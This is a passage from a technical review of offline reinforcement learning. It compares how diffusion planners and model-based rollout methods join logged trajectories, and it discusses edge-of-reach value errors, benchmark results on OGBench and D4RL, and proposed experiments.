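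The failures also occur outside the tasks that Clark and Shkurti designed. In the mazes of Ghugare and colleagues, each logged trajectory stays within one region, and neighbouring regions overlap by a single block. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (Luo, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) reports that Decision Diffuser reached 0, 30 and 0 per cent of the goals in the small, medium and large versions. It also shows a whole-trajectory planner whose plans for a distant goal collapse towards the centre of the maze. Hierarchical Diffuser places widely spaced waypoints and then fills in the states between them. On OGBench's logs of short trajectories, it never reached the goal in either giant maze.

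### Why planners copy

Diffusion planners are more likely to join parts of different trajectories when their networks have narrow windows, so that each state in a plan is influenced only by nearby states. Diffuser's U-Net was meant to work this way, but it repeatedly shortens the sequence and expands it again, which lets distant states influence each other. Clark and Shkurti measured this influence and found that, when data were scarce, the U-Net and the Transformer had wider effective windows than Eq-Net.

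**Position in the plan.** Suppose Log 2 in Case A took three steps to reach m, so that m is its fourth state and g its fifth. In the plan s0, m, g, those states are second and third. A network that uses absolute positions was trained on the step from m to g only in places four and five, and may not reproduce it earlier. Eq-Net avoids this problem by treating every position alike, but the U-Net does not, because its downsampling makes the output depend on where a state falls in the sequence.

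To separate the effect of a narrow window from the effect of ignoring position, Clark and Shkurti tested two networks. They gave Eq-Net position labels, so it kept its narrow window but could use position. They also trained a U-Net, which has a wide window, on trajectories with their beginnings cut off and their last state repeated to fill the space, so that it learned to ignore position. The Eq-Net with position labels generated more diverse routes than the U-Net, so the window seems to matter more, but neither came close to the diversity of the original Eq-Net.

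In OGBench's giant maze, the goal can be 30 cells from the start, but trajectories in the stitch dataset span only four cells. A plan as long as those trajectories would have to jump to reach the goal, and a longer plan would be unlike anything in the network's training data. Diffuser's convolutions allow a longer noise array, but lengthening it does not remove the problem if the network depends on position.

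**Unseen pairs of start and goal.** Fixing a plan's start and goal does not ensure that the network can connect them. In the test above, the same method of fixing them gave 0 per cent with the U-Net and 83.8 per cent with Eq-Net, so the difference came from the network. Training on short trajectories makes the problem worse, because they contain only pairs that are close together.

All three networks learned to combine routes in the first maze once they had enough training trajectories: roughly 56 for Eq-Net, 560 for the Transformer and 5,600 for the U-Net. Their effective windows also narrowed as the data grew, particularly in the late denoising steps. Each network's success rate dipped around the point where it began to combine routes, so the first new routes were often broken. Most OGBench environments have between 1,000 and 5,000 trajectories, but these thresholds come from one simple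 maze and may not carry over.

This may partly reconcile the early demonstrations with the later failures. Decision Diffuser was trained on 1,000 trajectories of only two kinds, and a network with so many similar examples is less likely to memorise each one. Results for image generators are also mixed. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* finds that, in some settings but not others, models can draw more objects than any training picture contained.

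An agent that replans often can combine trajectories even if its planner only copies them. In Case A, the planner might copy Log 1 from s0. After one action the agent is in m, where the planner can copy the end of Log 2 and lead the agent to g along a path that is in neither log. Clark and Shkurti found that Diffusion Policy, which generates short action sequences and replans often, combined behaviour about as well as Eq-Net.

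### CompDiffuser: denoising chunks together

CompDiffuser, the method of Luo and colleagues, builds short pieces into the planner. It divides a plan τ into K overlapping chunks, each of which depends only on its neighbours:

p(τ | start, goal) ∝ p(τ₁ | start, τ₂) · p(τ₂ | τ₁, τ₃) · … · p(τ_K | τ_(K−1), goal).

A single diffusion model supplies all these factors. For training, Luo and colleagues cut each logged trajectory into overlapping chunks and add noise to all of them at the same level. The network predicts the noise in one chunk, given the noisy parts of the neighbouring chunks that overlap it. In other training examples, the exact first or last state replaces one neighbour, so the network also learns to begin at a given start and finish at a given goal.

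Planning starts with K chunks of pure noise. At each noise level, the network denoises every chunk a little while looking at its neighbours, so a chunk that begins to take shape pulls the adjacent ones into line. After the last step, CompDiffuser blends the overlaps into one plan, and an inverse dynamics model supplies the actions. The chunks can be denoised in two ways:

- In parallel sampling, all chunks move down a noise level at the same time, each using the neighbours' previous versions.
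- In autoregressive sampling, they move one after another, so each chunk sees a cleaner version of the one before it. This is slower, but on the giant ant maze it raised success from 48 to 65 per cent.

In Case A, two chunks of two states each are enough. The first contains s0 and m, and the second contains m and g, so they share m. Each chunk occurs in the log, although the full plan does not. CompDiffuser thus copies short pieces by design and recombines them through their overlaps. In Case C, some chunk would have to cross the two unlogged states. Luo and colleagues expect plans to depart far from the logged trajectories only if the training data contain the intermediate chunks.

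### CompDiffuser's results

The table gives percentage success rates on OGBench's stitch logs. Quasimetric reinforcement learning and hierarchical implicit Q-learning are value-based methods. The first learns a distance between states that can depend on the direction of travel. Generative Skill Chaining, an earlier diffusion method, also composes short pieces but averages their overlapping predictions.

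| Maze | Quasimetric RL | Hierarchical implicit Q-learning | Generative Skill Chaining | CompDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, medium | 80 | 74 | 100 | 100 |
| Point, large | 84 | 13 | 100 | 100 |
| Point, giant | 50 | 0 | 29 | 68 |
| Ant, medium | 59 | 94 | 97 | 96 |
| Ant, large | 18 | 67 | 66 | 86 |
| Ant, giant | 0 | 21 | 20 | 65 |
| Humanoid, medium | 18 | 96 | 92 | 91 |
| Humanoid, large | 3 | 31 | 70 | 72 |
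| Humanoid, giant | 0 | 12 | 5 | 67 |

CompDiffuser's advantage is largest in the giant mazes. Luo and colleagues gave all methods longer episodes there than OGBench does, so hierarchical implicit Q-learning scores 21 in the giant ant maze, compared with the 2 that Park and colleagues reported. Luo and colleagues compared CompDiffuser with whole-plan generation in the mazes of Ghugare and colleagues, but did not test Diffuser. CompDiffuser reached every goal in those mazes, while Decision Diffuser reached almost none.

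Much of CompDiffuser's advantage over value learning depends on what the planner has to predict. In the ant and humanoid mazes, it plans only the robot's horizontal position and uses the inverse dynamics model to produce the walking. When Luo and colleagues had it plan all 29 dimensions of the ant's state, success fell from 86 to 66 per cent in the large maze and from 65 to 28 per cent in the giant one. Hierarchical implicit Q-learning, a value-learning method, scored 67 and 21 per cent in those mazes. *Compositional Visual Planning via Inference-Time Diffusion Scaling* (2026) similarly criticizes the field because most work on diffusion planning uses simple states that yield two-dimensional paths.

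CompDiffuser also benefits from replanning, which makes a new plan when the robot strays too far from the current one. Without it, success in the giant ant maze was 27 per cent. In the giant point maze, also without replanning, CompDiffuser's score changed little with the number of chunks, staying between 50 and 56 per cent with 7 to 12 chunks, while Generative Skill Chaining fell from 21 to 0. With too many chunks, plans wander back and forth to use up the extra steps.

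### When neighbouring chunks disagree

Clark and Shkurti found CompDiffuser comparable to Eq-Net on robot-arm tasks but weaker in their maze, where poor joins between chunks steered the point agent into obstacles. They used their own implementation of CompDiffuser with parallel sampling, which Luo and colleagues had found to be the weaker variant.

Sun, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning*, trace the bad joins to the way CompDiffuser merges its predictions. Suppose a chunk has one boundary value b and one interior value x, and the network predicts that x should equal b. If b is 0.2 and x is 1, the merging rule moves x towards 0.2 but does not use the mismatch to correct b. Sun and colleagues instead define an energy, which in this example is

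E = ½(x − b)².

Lowering E moves x down and b up at the same rate. No energy function could produce the first rule, because b affects the correction to x but x doesn't affect the correction to b. The merged update therefore does not lead towards the most probable plan under any single distribution over whole plans. Sun and colleagues add up the energies of all chunks and use the sum to correct CompDiffuser's sampler.

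In one toy example, two routes lead from start to goal, one through values near +1 and the other through values near −1, and each training chunk covers three consecutive values. CompDiffuser and an energy method both handled short plans well. When plans were three times as long, CompDiffuser often jumped between the routes, although each chunk looked normal on its own. In one giant ant maze, the energy method settled on a route after about a fifth of the denoising, while CompDiffuser took about seven tenths. The energy method also succeeded more often on a range of OGBench stitch tasks, at nearly the same speed.

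A value function could also guide the joins, but *Compositional Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for Extendable Planning* (2025) reports that a reliable one is hard to learn from suboptimal data. Its method uses more computation during planning instead.

### Lengthening the log first

If planners copy whole trajectories, one solution is to give them longer trajectories to copy. Lee and Choi do this in *State-Covering Trajectory Stitching for Diffusion Planners*. Their method, SCoTS, uses the same kind of abstract space as ASTRO and builds each long trajectory as follows.

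1. Take a random segment from the log, and choose a random direction z in the abstract space.
2. Find the logged segments that begin closest to where the trajectory currently ends.
3. Score each segment by P + βN, where P is its progress in direction z and N is the average distance from its end to the nearest places already visited. With β = 2, a segment with P = 3 and N = 1 scores 5 and beats one with P = 4 and N = 0.3, which scores 4.6.
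4. Use a diffusion model to generate a path from the current end to the end of the winning segment, add it to the trajectory and repeat from step 2.

An inverse dynamics model supplies the actions. Unlike DiffStitch, SCoTS needs no rewards. The random directions spread the new trajectories across the maze, and the generated paths smooth the joins. In the giant ant maze, Lee and Choi compared the generated transitions with the true dynamics and found much smaller errors at the joins with smoothing than without it.

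They trained Hierarchical Diffuser and hierarchical implicit Q-learning on the result. Trajectories in the explore logs cover only two or three cells each.

| Log | Hierarchical Diffuser, original log | Hierarchical Diffuser, SCoTS log | Hierarchical implicit Q-learning, SCoTS log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, medium, stitch | 24 | 100 | 82 |
| Point, large, stitch | 17 | 100 | 67 |
| Point, giant, stitch | 0 | 100 | 27 |
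| Ant, medium, stitch | 71 | 97 | 94 |
| Ant, large, stitch | 36 | 93 | 91 |
| Ant, giant, stitch | 0 | 87 | 55 |
| Ant, medium, explore | 42 | 99 | 94 |
| Ant, large, explore | 13 | 98 | 77 |

The planner trained on the SCoTS log beat CompDiffuser in the giant ant maze, and the gap was far larger without replanning, at 84 against 27 per cent. Some of that difference may come from the controllers, since the SCoTS planner uses a value-based one and CompDiffuser uses an inverse dynamics model. Hierarchical implicit Q-learning rose from 2 to 55 in the same maze, so longer trajectories help methods other than planners too. Lee and Choi list two limitations of SCoTS, its extra computation and the symmetric distance it shares with ASTRO.

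In *Extendable Long-Horizon Planning via Hierarchical Multiscale Diffusion*, Chen, Hamed and colleagues (2025) lengthen the trajectories in a dataset over several rounds. A diffusion model extends a logged trajectory, and the method picks another trajectory that begins close to some state in the extension. It then regenerates the connecting piece so that it leads into the chosen trajectory. The linear version adds an original short trajectory each round. The exponential version joins the results of the previous round to each other, so trajectories grow much faster.

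The planner uses one network at several time scales. With ten subgoals per level, for example, the lowest level covers 10 steps, the next 100 and the third 1,000. Each pair of neighbouring subgoals becomes the start and goal of a plan one level down. A separate network predicts which level to start at, so that the planner does not generate a 1,000-step detour to a nearby goal.

Chen and colleagues also noticed that the hand-written controller used to execute plans in these mazes could reach the goal even when the plan was very poor, so they let it act only near the goal. Diffuser's original maze experiments relied on the same kind of controller, which may explain part of their high scores. In the table, each training trajectory's start and end were at most five cells apart before lengthening, and the scores are normalised returns for a fixed goal.

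| Maze | Diffuser, short log | Diffuser, lengthened log | Multiscale planner, lengthened log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 45.8 | 114.4 | 166.9 |
| Giant | 77.2 | 114.6 | 177.4 |
| Extra large | 14.1 | 23.0 | 82.1 |

Training on longer trajectories raised Diffuser's score in the largest maze only from 14.1 to 23.0, with standard errors of 4.9 and 3.4. Long examples to copy were not enough for Diffuser, and the multiscale planner did much better on the same data. Growing trajectories exponentially requires many samples. After seven rounds in the largest maze, the score was 30.0 with one million samples per round and 120.5 with four million. Some joined trajectories appear to pass through walls, though Chen and colleagues say this did not hurt overall performance.

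Neither method settles whether diffusion planners recombine trajectories or copy them. The joined trajectories are already in the training data, so a planner that copied whole trajectories could also score well.

### An experiment that would separate the two

The cleanest evidence would come from training the same planner on three versions of a log, each with the same maze and number of trajectories. In the first version, some trajectories cover the whole test route. In the second, the route exists only as two halves that share a junction. In the third, a gap of a few unlogged steps separates the halves. In the last two versions, no trajectory would contain both a test start and its goal, and the trajectories would not be lengthened before training.

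The planner would generate one complete plan, which a simple controller would follow without replanning. A planner that copies whole trajectories should succeed only on the first log, and one that recombines them should succeed on the first two. Success on the third would mean that the planner had filled in a missing stretch, as Case C requires. The simulator would have to check each step, because a plan that passes through a wall would also join the halves.

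It would help to record the longest stretch of each plan that matches a single logged trajectory, because the success rate alone does not show how much a planner copied. Clark and Shkurti's test with unseen start-goal pairs comes closest to the second log. It generates whole plans without replanning but has no version with a gap. The OGBench scores are harder to interpret because they also depend on replanning and on how well a second network turns a planned position into steps. Repeating the three-log test at several data sizes would show whether a planner that fails on the second log cannot combine trajectories or has just seen too few of them.

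## Why do model rollouts fail: wrong models or short horizons?

Methods that train a policy inside a learned dynamics model usually keep their rollouts to a few steps to limit compounding error. But when Sims and colleagues gave these methods a perfect model, most of the scores collapsed. If compounding error were the whole problem, a better model would give a better policy, and a perfect one would make penalties unnecessary.

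### The evidence against the models

Evidence supports the usual account that rollouts fail because model errors compound. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), compounding error is especially severe in tasks with rich images or a lot of physical contact. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares one-step models with a diffusion model that predicts a whole sequence at once. Scores with the one-step models dropped clearly as rollouts grew from one step to five.

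In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), a paper on training robot policies, one type of model used to roll out camera images began to drift from several recorded trajectories at about step 50. By step 100, its predictions were severely corrupted on all three recordings from a benchmark of long tasks.

Learned models are far more accurate on D4RL's locomotion tasks, so these results do not show that model error causes five-step rollouts to fail there.

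### Perfect dynamics, worse policies

Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and changed nothing else in the algorithm. MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE all base their penalties on the model's uncertainty, which is zero for a perfect model. Their penalties therefore become zero, leaving an ordinary actor-critic algorithm trained on short rollouts from logged states, so Sims and colleagues treat one experiment as a test of every method of this kind.

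On Hopper medium-expert, MOBILE scored 112.6 with the learned model and 6.1 with the true dynamics. On all three Walker2d datasets, switching to the true dynamics lowered the score from at least 87 to below 8. The average over nine datasets fell from 96.7 to 38.5, although two of the HalfCheetah scores hardly changed. On Walker2d medium-expert, Sims and colleagues also blended the learned model's predictions with the true ones in varying proportions, and MOPO failed as the blend approached the true dynamics.

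Online reinforcement learning also uses the true dynamics, and it works on these robots. The remaining difference is that online methods collect whole episodes, while these methods collect a few steps at a time from logged starting points.

### Edge-of-reach states

A rollout takes no action from its last state. That state's value is used in the target of a Bellman update, but no update corrects the value unless the state also appears in the logged data or earlier in another rollout.

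Consider a corridor of numbered states, where each action moves the agent one state to the right or leaves it in place. The log covers states 0 and 1, and rollouts last two steps. The two that go furthest are

- 0 → 1 → 2
- 1 → 2 → 3

State 2 ends the first rollout, but the second rollout continues from it, so the training data include an action taken in state 2. State 3 can only be the last state of a rollout, so the data never include an action taken there, however many rollouts the policy runs. Sims and colleagues call state 3 an edge-of-reach state, because some policy can reach it from a logged state in exactly the number of steps in a rollout, but no policy can reach it sooner.

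Suppose all rewards are 0, so every true value is 0, but the network gives some action in state 3 a value of 30. With a discount of 0.9, moving from 2 to 3 gets a value of 27, moving from 1 to 2 gets 24.3 and moving from 0 to 1 gets 21.9. The policy now prefers to walk right, and more rollouts do not correct the error. With a table of values, the error would stop growing here. A neural network shares its weights across states, so raising the value of state 2 can also raise the value of state 3, and the next round of updates then starts from a higher number.

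An error ε at the last state of a k-step rollout adds γᵏ⁻ᵗε to the estimate at step t. With γ = 0.99 and five-step rollouts, about 95 per cent of the error reaches the estimate at the start.

This is the same extrapolation error that occurs in ordinary offline Q-learning, except that it is caused by an unfamiliar state at the end of a rollout instead of an untried action in a familiar state.

Sims and colleagues also checked whether model error could explain the inflated values. On Walker2d medium-expert, Q-values grew beyond 10¹⁰ without a penalty during training. At a discount of 0.99, such values would require rewards of about 10⁸ a step. The average reward in the rollouts was 3.96 a step, the same as with the true dynamics. On the other two datasets they checked, the model's rewards were slightly lower than the true ones.

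### Correcting 0.4 per cent of states

To test the explanation, Sims and colleagues built a small environment in which each action moves the agent across a plane. Rollouts start inside a square and last 10 steps, while a full episode lasts 30. The agent trains with the true dynamics, so any failure must come from cutting the rollouts short.

Performance improved for the first 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to move toward actions it had never tried, and after about 160 rounds it reached the edge-of-reach states. From then on, the Q-values grew without limit. The final policy headed for an arbitrary point on the edge, regardless of the rewards.

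Sims and colleagues then repeated the training, except that they supplied the correct value whenever an update needed the value of an edge-of-reach state. This affected only 0.4 per cent of the states used in training, yet the agent learned the task. The fix can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the correct values. The experiment also didn't measure how much damage an inaccurate model would add.

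### The minimum over several Q-functions

Their practical fix, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), trains an ensemble of Q-networks, usually ten, and uses the lowest estimate in every target:

r + γ · min Qᵢ(s′, a′),

where the minimum runs over the networks i. The networks agree where updates have trained them and tend to disagree elsewhere. If three networks value an action in state 3 at 30, 4 and −6, the target for moving there is 0.9 × (−6) = −5.4 instead of 27. In state 2, where all three are close to 0, taking the minimum changes almost nothing. RAVL also adds a term that keeps the networks from becoming too similar.

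| Log | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
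| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
| Average | 96.7 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

RAVL works about equally well with a learned model or the true dynamics. The comparison with MOBILE slightly favours RAVL, because Sims and colleagues retuned RAVL's diversity setting for the true dynamics, while tuning MOBILE's penalty makes no difference once the uncertainty is zero. With learned models, RAVL averages 77.3 over the twelve D4RL locomotion logs, between MOBILE and EDAC, RAVL's model-free counterpart. On two HalfCheetah logs, RAVL beats EDAC by about 13 points. Sims and colleagues attribute this to RAVL giving the policy more freedom. EDAC lowers the value of actions that differ from the logged ones, whereas RAVL lets the policy try them in the model, so its ensemble lowers values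 mainly at the edge of what the rollouts can reach.

Sims and colleagues argue that the old penalties addressed the wrong problem and worked by accident, because dynamics models tend to be uncertain far from the logged data, where edge-of-reach states also lie. On three datasets, the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's Q-networks was 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27. These modest correlations support only part of the explanation. On tasks with camera images, RAVL did better when Sims and colleagues kept a penalty for model uncertainty, so model errors probably matter there.

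### One-step links and one-step rollouts

A one-step rollout and a link that Trajectory Stitching adds both use a learned model for a single step. The link ends in a logged state with a recorded continuation, while the rollout ends in a model-generated state that usually has none.

In an appendix, Sims and colleagues explain that Q-learning needs training to cover both the next state and the next action in that state. Ordinary Q-learning on complete logged trajectories covers the next state but often not the next action. Short rollouts cover the next action, because the policy tries its own actions, but they often end in a state that training doesn't cover. A link followed by a logged action meets both conditions, unless it leads to the last state of a trajectory that the recording cut short.

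| | One-step link | One-step rollout |
|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | The action that leads to a chosen logged state | The state that follows a chosen action |
| What follows | A recorded continuation | Usually nothing |
| Main risk | No single action makes the move | The value of the end state is untrained |
| Case B | Finds the shortcut if the link passes the method's checks | Finds it if no untrained state looks better |
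| Case C | Cannot cross the gap | Needs rollouts of at least three steps |

In Case B, the shortcut from s0 to m′ is worth 9. Suppose another unlogged action leads to a state y, which has a true value of 0 but which the untrained network values at 30. One-step rollouts value that action at 27, so the policy goes to y, even though the model predicts both moves perfectly. Taking the minimum over several Q-functions prevents this if at least one network gives y a value below 10. A method that adds links never links to y, because y isn't in the log.

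Rollouts also have advantages over links. The policy chooses an action and the model predicts the result, so the method doesn't need to find an action for a move that may be impossible. When outcomes are random, many rollouts average over them, whereas a link treats a lucky outcome as one the agent can choose. Either method can send the agent into a wall that isn't recorded in the log.

With real robots, the difference is smaller than the table suggests, because StaCQ's useful links on Walker2d medium ended near a logged state rather than exactly on one. Such a link relies on nearby states having similar values, as does a rollout that lands close to m′, but only the rollout can end far from any logged state.

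In Case C, one-step rollouts from m end at p, the first unlogged state on the route. p is an edge-of-reach state, so its value is arbitrary. Three-step rollouts can cross the gap to m′ and give m its correct value of 7.29.

Longer rollouts move the edge further out but do not remove it. If an unlogged state three steps from m has an untrained value of 30, going there looks worth 30 × 0.9³ = 21.9, so the policy prefers it to the real route, which is worth 7.29. The discounted value of the unlogged state falls below 7.29 only when the edge is at least 14 steps away. This favors long rollouts, provided the model stays accurate enough.

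### Hundreds of steps without a penalty

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) bases its method, NEUBAY, on the argument that a long rollout depends less on the unreliable learned value at its end and more on the model's rewards. The value target for a rollout of H steps adds H predicted rewards to a learned value multiplied by γᴴ. With γ = 0.99, that multiplier is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512.

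The NEUBAY paper also argues against penalties in principle. In a small example, the log contains plays of only one of two slot machines, and that machine pays out half the time. An agent with a large uncertainty penalty always plays the machine it knows. NEUBAY's policy aims for the best average return over all the environments that fit the log, so it tries the unknown machine and then settles on the better one. It loses a little if the unknown machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

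To apply this to robots, NEUBAY trains 100 dynamics models, each representing one possible environment. Every rollout starts from a logged state and uses a single model throughout. The policy is a recurrent network that keeps a memory of the episode so far, so it can adapt to the environment it is in.

Two design choices make long rollouts possible. First, layer normalisation rescales the features inside each model, which limits how far a predicted state can move in one step. Without it, the predicted states on HalfCheetah medium-expert diverged after about ten steps. Normalisation prevents this divergence but does not make the predictions correct. Second, a rollout ends when the disagreement between models exceeds a threshold, which by default is the greatest disagreement on any logged state-action pair.

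In 21 of the 23 tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, a quarter of the rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. Ni and colleagues then lowered the threshold to a percentile of the disagreement on logged pairs, which ended rollouts sooner. The table shows the average normalised scores.

| Benchmark | Maximum | 99.9th percentile | 99th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
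| D4RL locomotion (12 logs) | 80.1 | 69.6 | 45.1 | 22.5 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9 logs) | 64.7 | 58.8 | 36.3 | 16.7 |
| Adroit hand (3 logs) | 42.2 | 17.8 | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| AntMaze (4 logs) | 43.2 | 35.8 | 38.4 | 32.7 |

When scores collapsed, the Q-values were far too high, as the edge-of-reach account predicts. NeoRL is a benchmark with the same three robots but narrower data. The averages for Adroit and AntMaze exclude the logs on which NEUBAY scored zero. The threshold mattered much less in AntMaze, so something else limits the method there.

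NEUBAY had the best average score on seven of 33 datasets, and three of those leads were statistically significant. On D4RL locomotion, it scored 80.1, about the same as MOBILE (80.0) but below the best conservative method (83.6). On AntMaze, it averaged 28.8, while the best model-based method scored 64.9. It was among the best methods on 10 of the 18 datasets with poor or varied data, but on only 3 of the 15 with narrow data. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by running the policies in the real environment.

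Removing the penalty can hurt performance. On Hopper medium, NEUBAY scored 54.2 without a penalty and 105.8 with one. Across D4RL locomotion, however, a small penalty barely changed the average score, and the largest penalty reduced it to 57.4.

According to Ni and colleagues, MOReL had already used rollouts of up to 500 steps. So the collapse that Sims and colleagues demonstrated with short rollouts may not apply to MOReL, even though its cut-off also disappears under a perfect model.

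Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2026) go further in *ADM-V2* and run rollouts for the full length of an episode. They report the first state-of-the-art results with such rollouts on D4RL and NeoRL, but their method still uses a penalty. Ni and colleagues interpret these results as showing that long rollouts help most under a strong penalty and can hurt under a weak one.

### Can the models tell when to stop?

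NEUBAY depends on the models disagreeing when they are wrong. Ni and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.80 between disagreement and accumulated error on HalfCheetah medium-expert. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found a correlation of only 0.31 on HalfCheetah medium. Over the first ten steps of a rollout, the prediction error rose from about 0.03 to 0.14 while the disagreement barely changed.

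Their alternative evaluates several steps together. A network encodes the most recent steps of the rollout, and the method measures how far this code is from the nearest codes of logged sequences. The rollout stops when the distance becomes unusually large. This distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the prediction error. With 100 trajectories instead of the usual 1,000, the method raised the normalised return on HalfCheetah medium from about 67 to 88, close to the 93 that the same algorithm achieved on the full log without a model.

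The accepted rollouts were short, averaging 6.2 steps on HalfCheetah, 4.8 on Hopper and 3.7 on Walker2d. Kim and Sreenath had a tenth of the data and seven networks instead of 100, so their models were probably worse than NEUBAY's. Their policy also stays close to the logged behaviour, which should keep it away from edge-of-reach states. Short rollouts can therefore work without a penalty on model uncertainty, as long as something else restrains the policy.

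Stopping rollouts when a sequence looks unfamiliar could be a problem for stitching. In Case A, the sequence s0, m, g joins two logged steps but occurs in no logged trajectory, so the method could reject it. The risk is greater because the encoder learns to separate sequences from different trajectories.

### Ten actions at a time

Another way to predict far ahead is to call the model less often. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park et al., 2025) introduces MAC, whose model takes ten actions at once and predicts the state after the tenth. A 100-step rollout therefore takes ten calls, so errors compound over ten predictions instead of a hundred.

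The policy also works in blocks of ten actions. A generative network trained to imitate the logged blocks proposes several for the current state, and a Q-network picks one. MAC doesn't need an uncertainty penalty because the proposals resemble logged behaviour. The success rates below, in per cent, are for policies trained on logs of 100 million transitions. SHARSA is the value-learning method that shortens the horizon without a model.

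| Task | SHARSA | MOPO | MAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, medium maze | 95 | 27 | 36 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Two cubes | 95 | 25 | 100 |
| Eight cubes | 19 | 0 | 30 |
| 3 × 3 button puzzle | 100 | 19 | 100 |
| 4 × 5 button puzzle | 91 | 0 | 99 |

MAC solved the eight-cube task with blocks of actions but could not solve it at all with single actions. Blocks of 25 were too long, partly because nobody can predict 25 steps of manipulation well without new observations. On the 4 × 5 puzzle, the prediction error of a one-step model diverged over 100 steps, while models with longer blocks stayed much more accurate. Replacing the generative policy with a simple Gaussian one reduced success on the single-cube task from 100 to 2 per cent.

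MAC can join trajectories only between action blocks, unless the network generalises. In Case A, the log contains no two-action block from s0 to g, so a policy that proposes only logged two-action blocks would miss the join at m. In Case B, the policy would not normally propose the shortcut from s0, because no logged trajectory took it.

The MAC paper attributes the method's failures in the humanoid mazes to contact. A foot hitting the ground changes the motion abruptly, which makes the dynamics hard to predict.

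### Predicting any number of steps at once

Chung, Lee and Oh (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*, avoid repeated predictions altogether. Their model takes a state, an action and a number n, and generates a state the agent might be in n steps later if it takes that action and then follows the current policy. Unlike MAC's model, it doesn't need the later actions as input.

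The log doesn't contain the current policy's future, so the model learns it by bootstrapping. For n = 1, the target is the logged next state. For n = 5, the method takes the logged next state, lets the policy choose an action there, and uses the model's prediction four steps later as the target. Errors can still build up during training, but not along a rollout. To limit them, the method begins with short horizons, caps their length and uses the logged next action 30 per cent of the time.

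The value target combines the logged reward with the predicted reward and the Q-value at the generated state. Chung and colleagues draw n at random each time. At the end of training, their settings give an effective horizon of about five steps on standard tasks and ten on long ones, compared with hundreds for NEUBAY. The Q-network trains only on logged state-action pairs, so its values at generated states may be as untrained as those at edge-of-reach states. A cloning term that keeps the policy close to the logged data probably limits the resulting errors.

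Chung and colleagues tested their method on 100 OGBench tasks. The table shows average success rates, in per cent, for their method and four alternatives that train a policy the same way. The first alternative uses neither a model nor multi-step targets, and the second repeatedly rolls out a one-step model. The third uses multi-step returns from the logged data, and the fourth uses an older model that predicts a future state without specifying how far ahead it is.

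| Tasks | No model | One-step model | Logged returns | Older direct model | Universal horizon model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (50) | 35 | 45 | 52 | 48 | 55 |
| Noisy data (25) | 23 | 32 | 23 | 38 | 39 |
| Long tasks (25) | 5 | 5 | 13 | 16 | 22 |

The one-step model gives the clearest evidence for the usual account. With the same settings except for the strength of the cloning term, it did no better on long tasks than using no model. Horizons on these tasks are only about ten steps, so compounding error seems to matter even over short distances. The logged returns did well on standard data but poorly on noisy data, where the recorded actions are a bad guide to the returns of a better policy.

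The new model also did poorly in the giant humanoid maze, where it reached 10 per cent, against 46 per cent for logged returns. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that when data is scarce, its predictions can go beyond the logged data, and that longer horizons may need larger networks.

Their results also cast doubt on unpredictable contacts as the main cause of MAC's weakness in mazes. On the standard medium humanoid maze, MAC succeeded 2 per cent of the time and the repeated one-step model 64 per cent, though such contacts should have hurt the one-step model at least as much. Chung and colleagues instead suspect MAC's policy, because picking the best of several imitated blocks of actions may work badly when there are many joints to control.

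### An experiment to separate the causes

The evidence so far for the two explanations comes from different benchmarks. Edge-of-reach states explain the collapse on D4RL's walking robots, where short rollouts are accurate. On OGBench, replacing repeated predictions with direct ones helped, which points to model error. Testing both explanations on the same tasks would require changing the model and the value at the end of the rollout separately.

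One experiment would keep the learned model but supply correct values at the last state of each rollout. In a simulator, researchers can get these values by placing the robot in that state and running the current policy to see how much reward it earns. Sims and colleagues did something similar, but only in a small environment with perfect dynamics. If training with the learned model then produced a good policy without a penalty, the main problem would have been the values at the last state. If the policy still failed, the cause would be the model.

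The other version would use the true dynamics with learned end values and vary the rollout length from one step to a full episode. If short horizons cause the failures, scores should rise with length until no ensemble or penalty is necessary. Repeating the experiment with the learned model, and with blends of the learned and true dynamics, would show the length at which model error begins to outweigh the benefit of a longer rollout. On the edge-of-reach account, that length should increase as the model improves.

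To test stitching, some of the logs should contain a gap a few steps wide, like the one in Case C. The researchers could then record whether the policy crosses the gap to a logged state or heads for an overvalued state beyond the log. The score alone cannot show whether a policy missed the route or went elsewhere because of a false value. The researchers would have to use the same settings for every rollout length and model, because tuning each combination in the simulator could hide the difference that the experiment is meant to measure.

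## Does stitching require temporal-difference learning?

Bootstrapping spreads value errors from untried actions and edge-of-reach states, which is one reason to avoid it. Monte Carlo methods avoid it by learning values from the returns observed later in the same trajectory. Other methods learn no values and train the policy by supervised learning. In both cases, each training example normally comes from a single trajectory, so it is not obvious how these methods could join parts of different trajectories.

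### Decision Transformer on Case A

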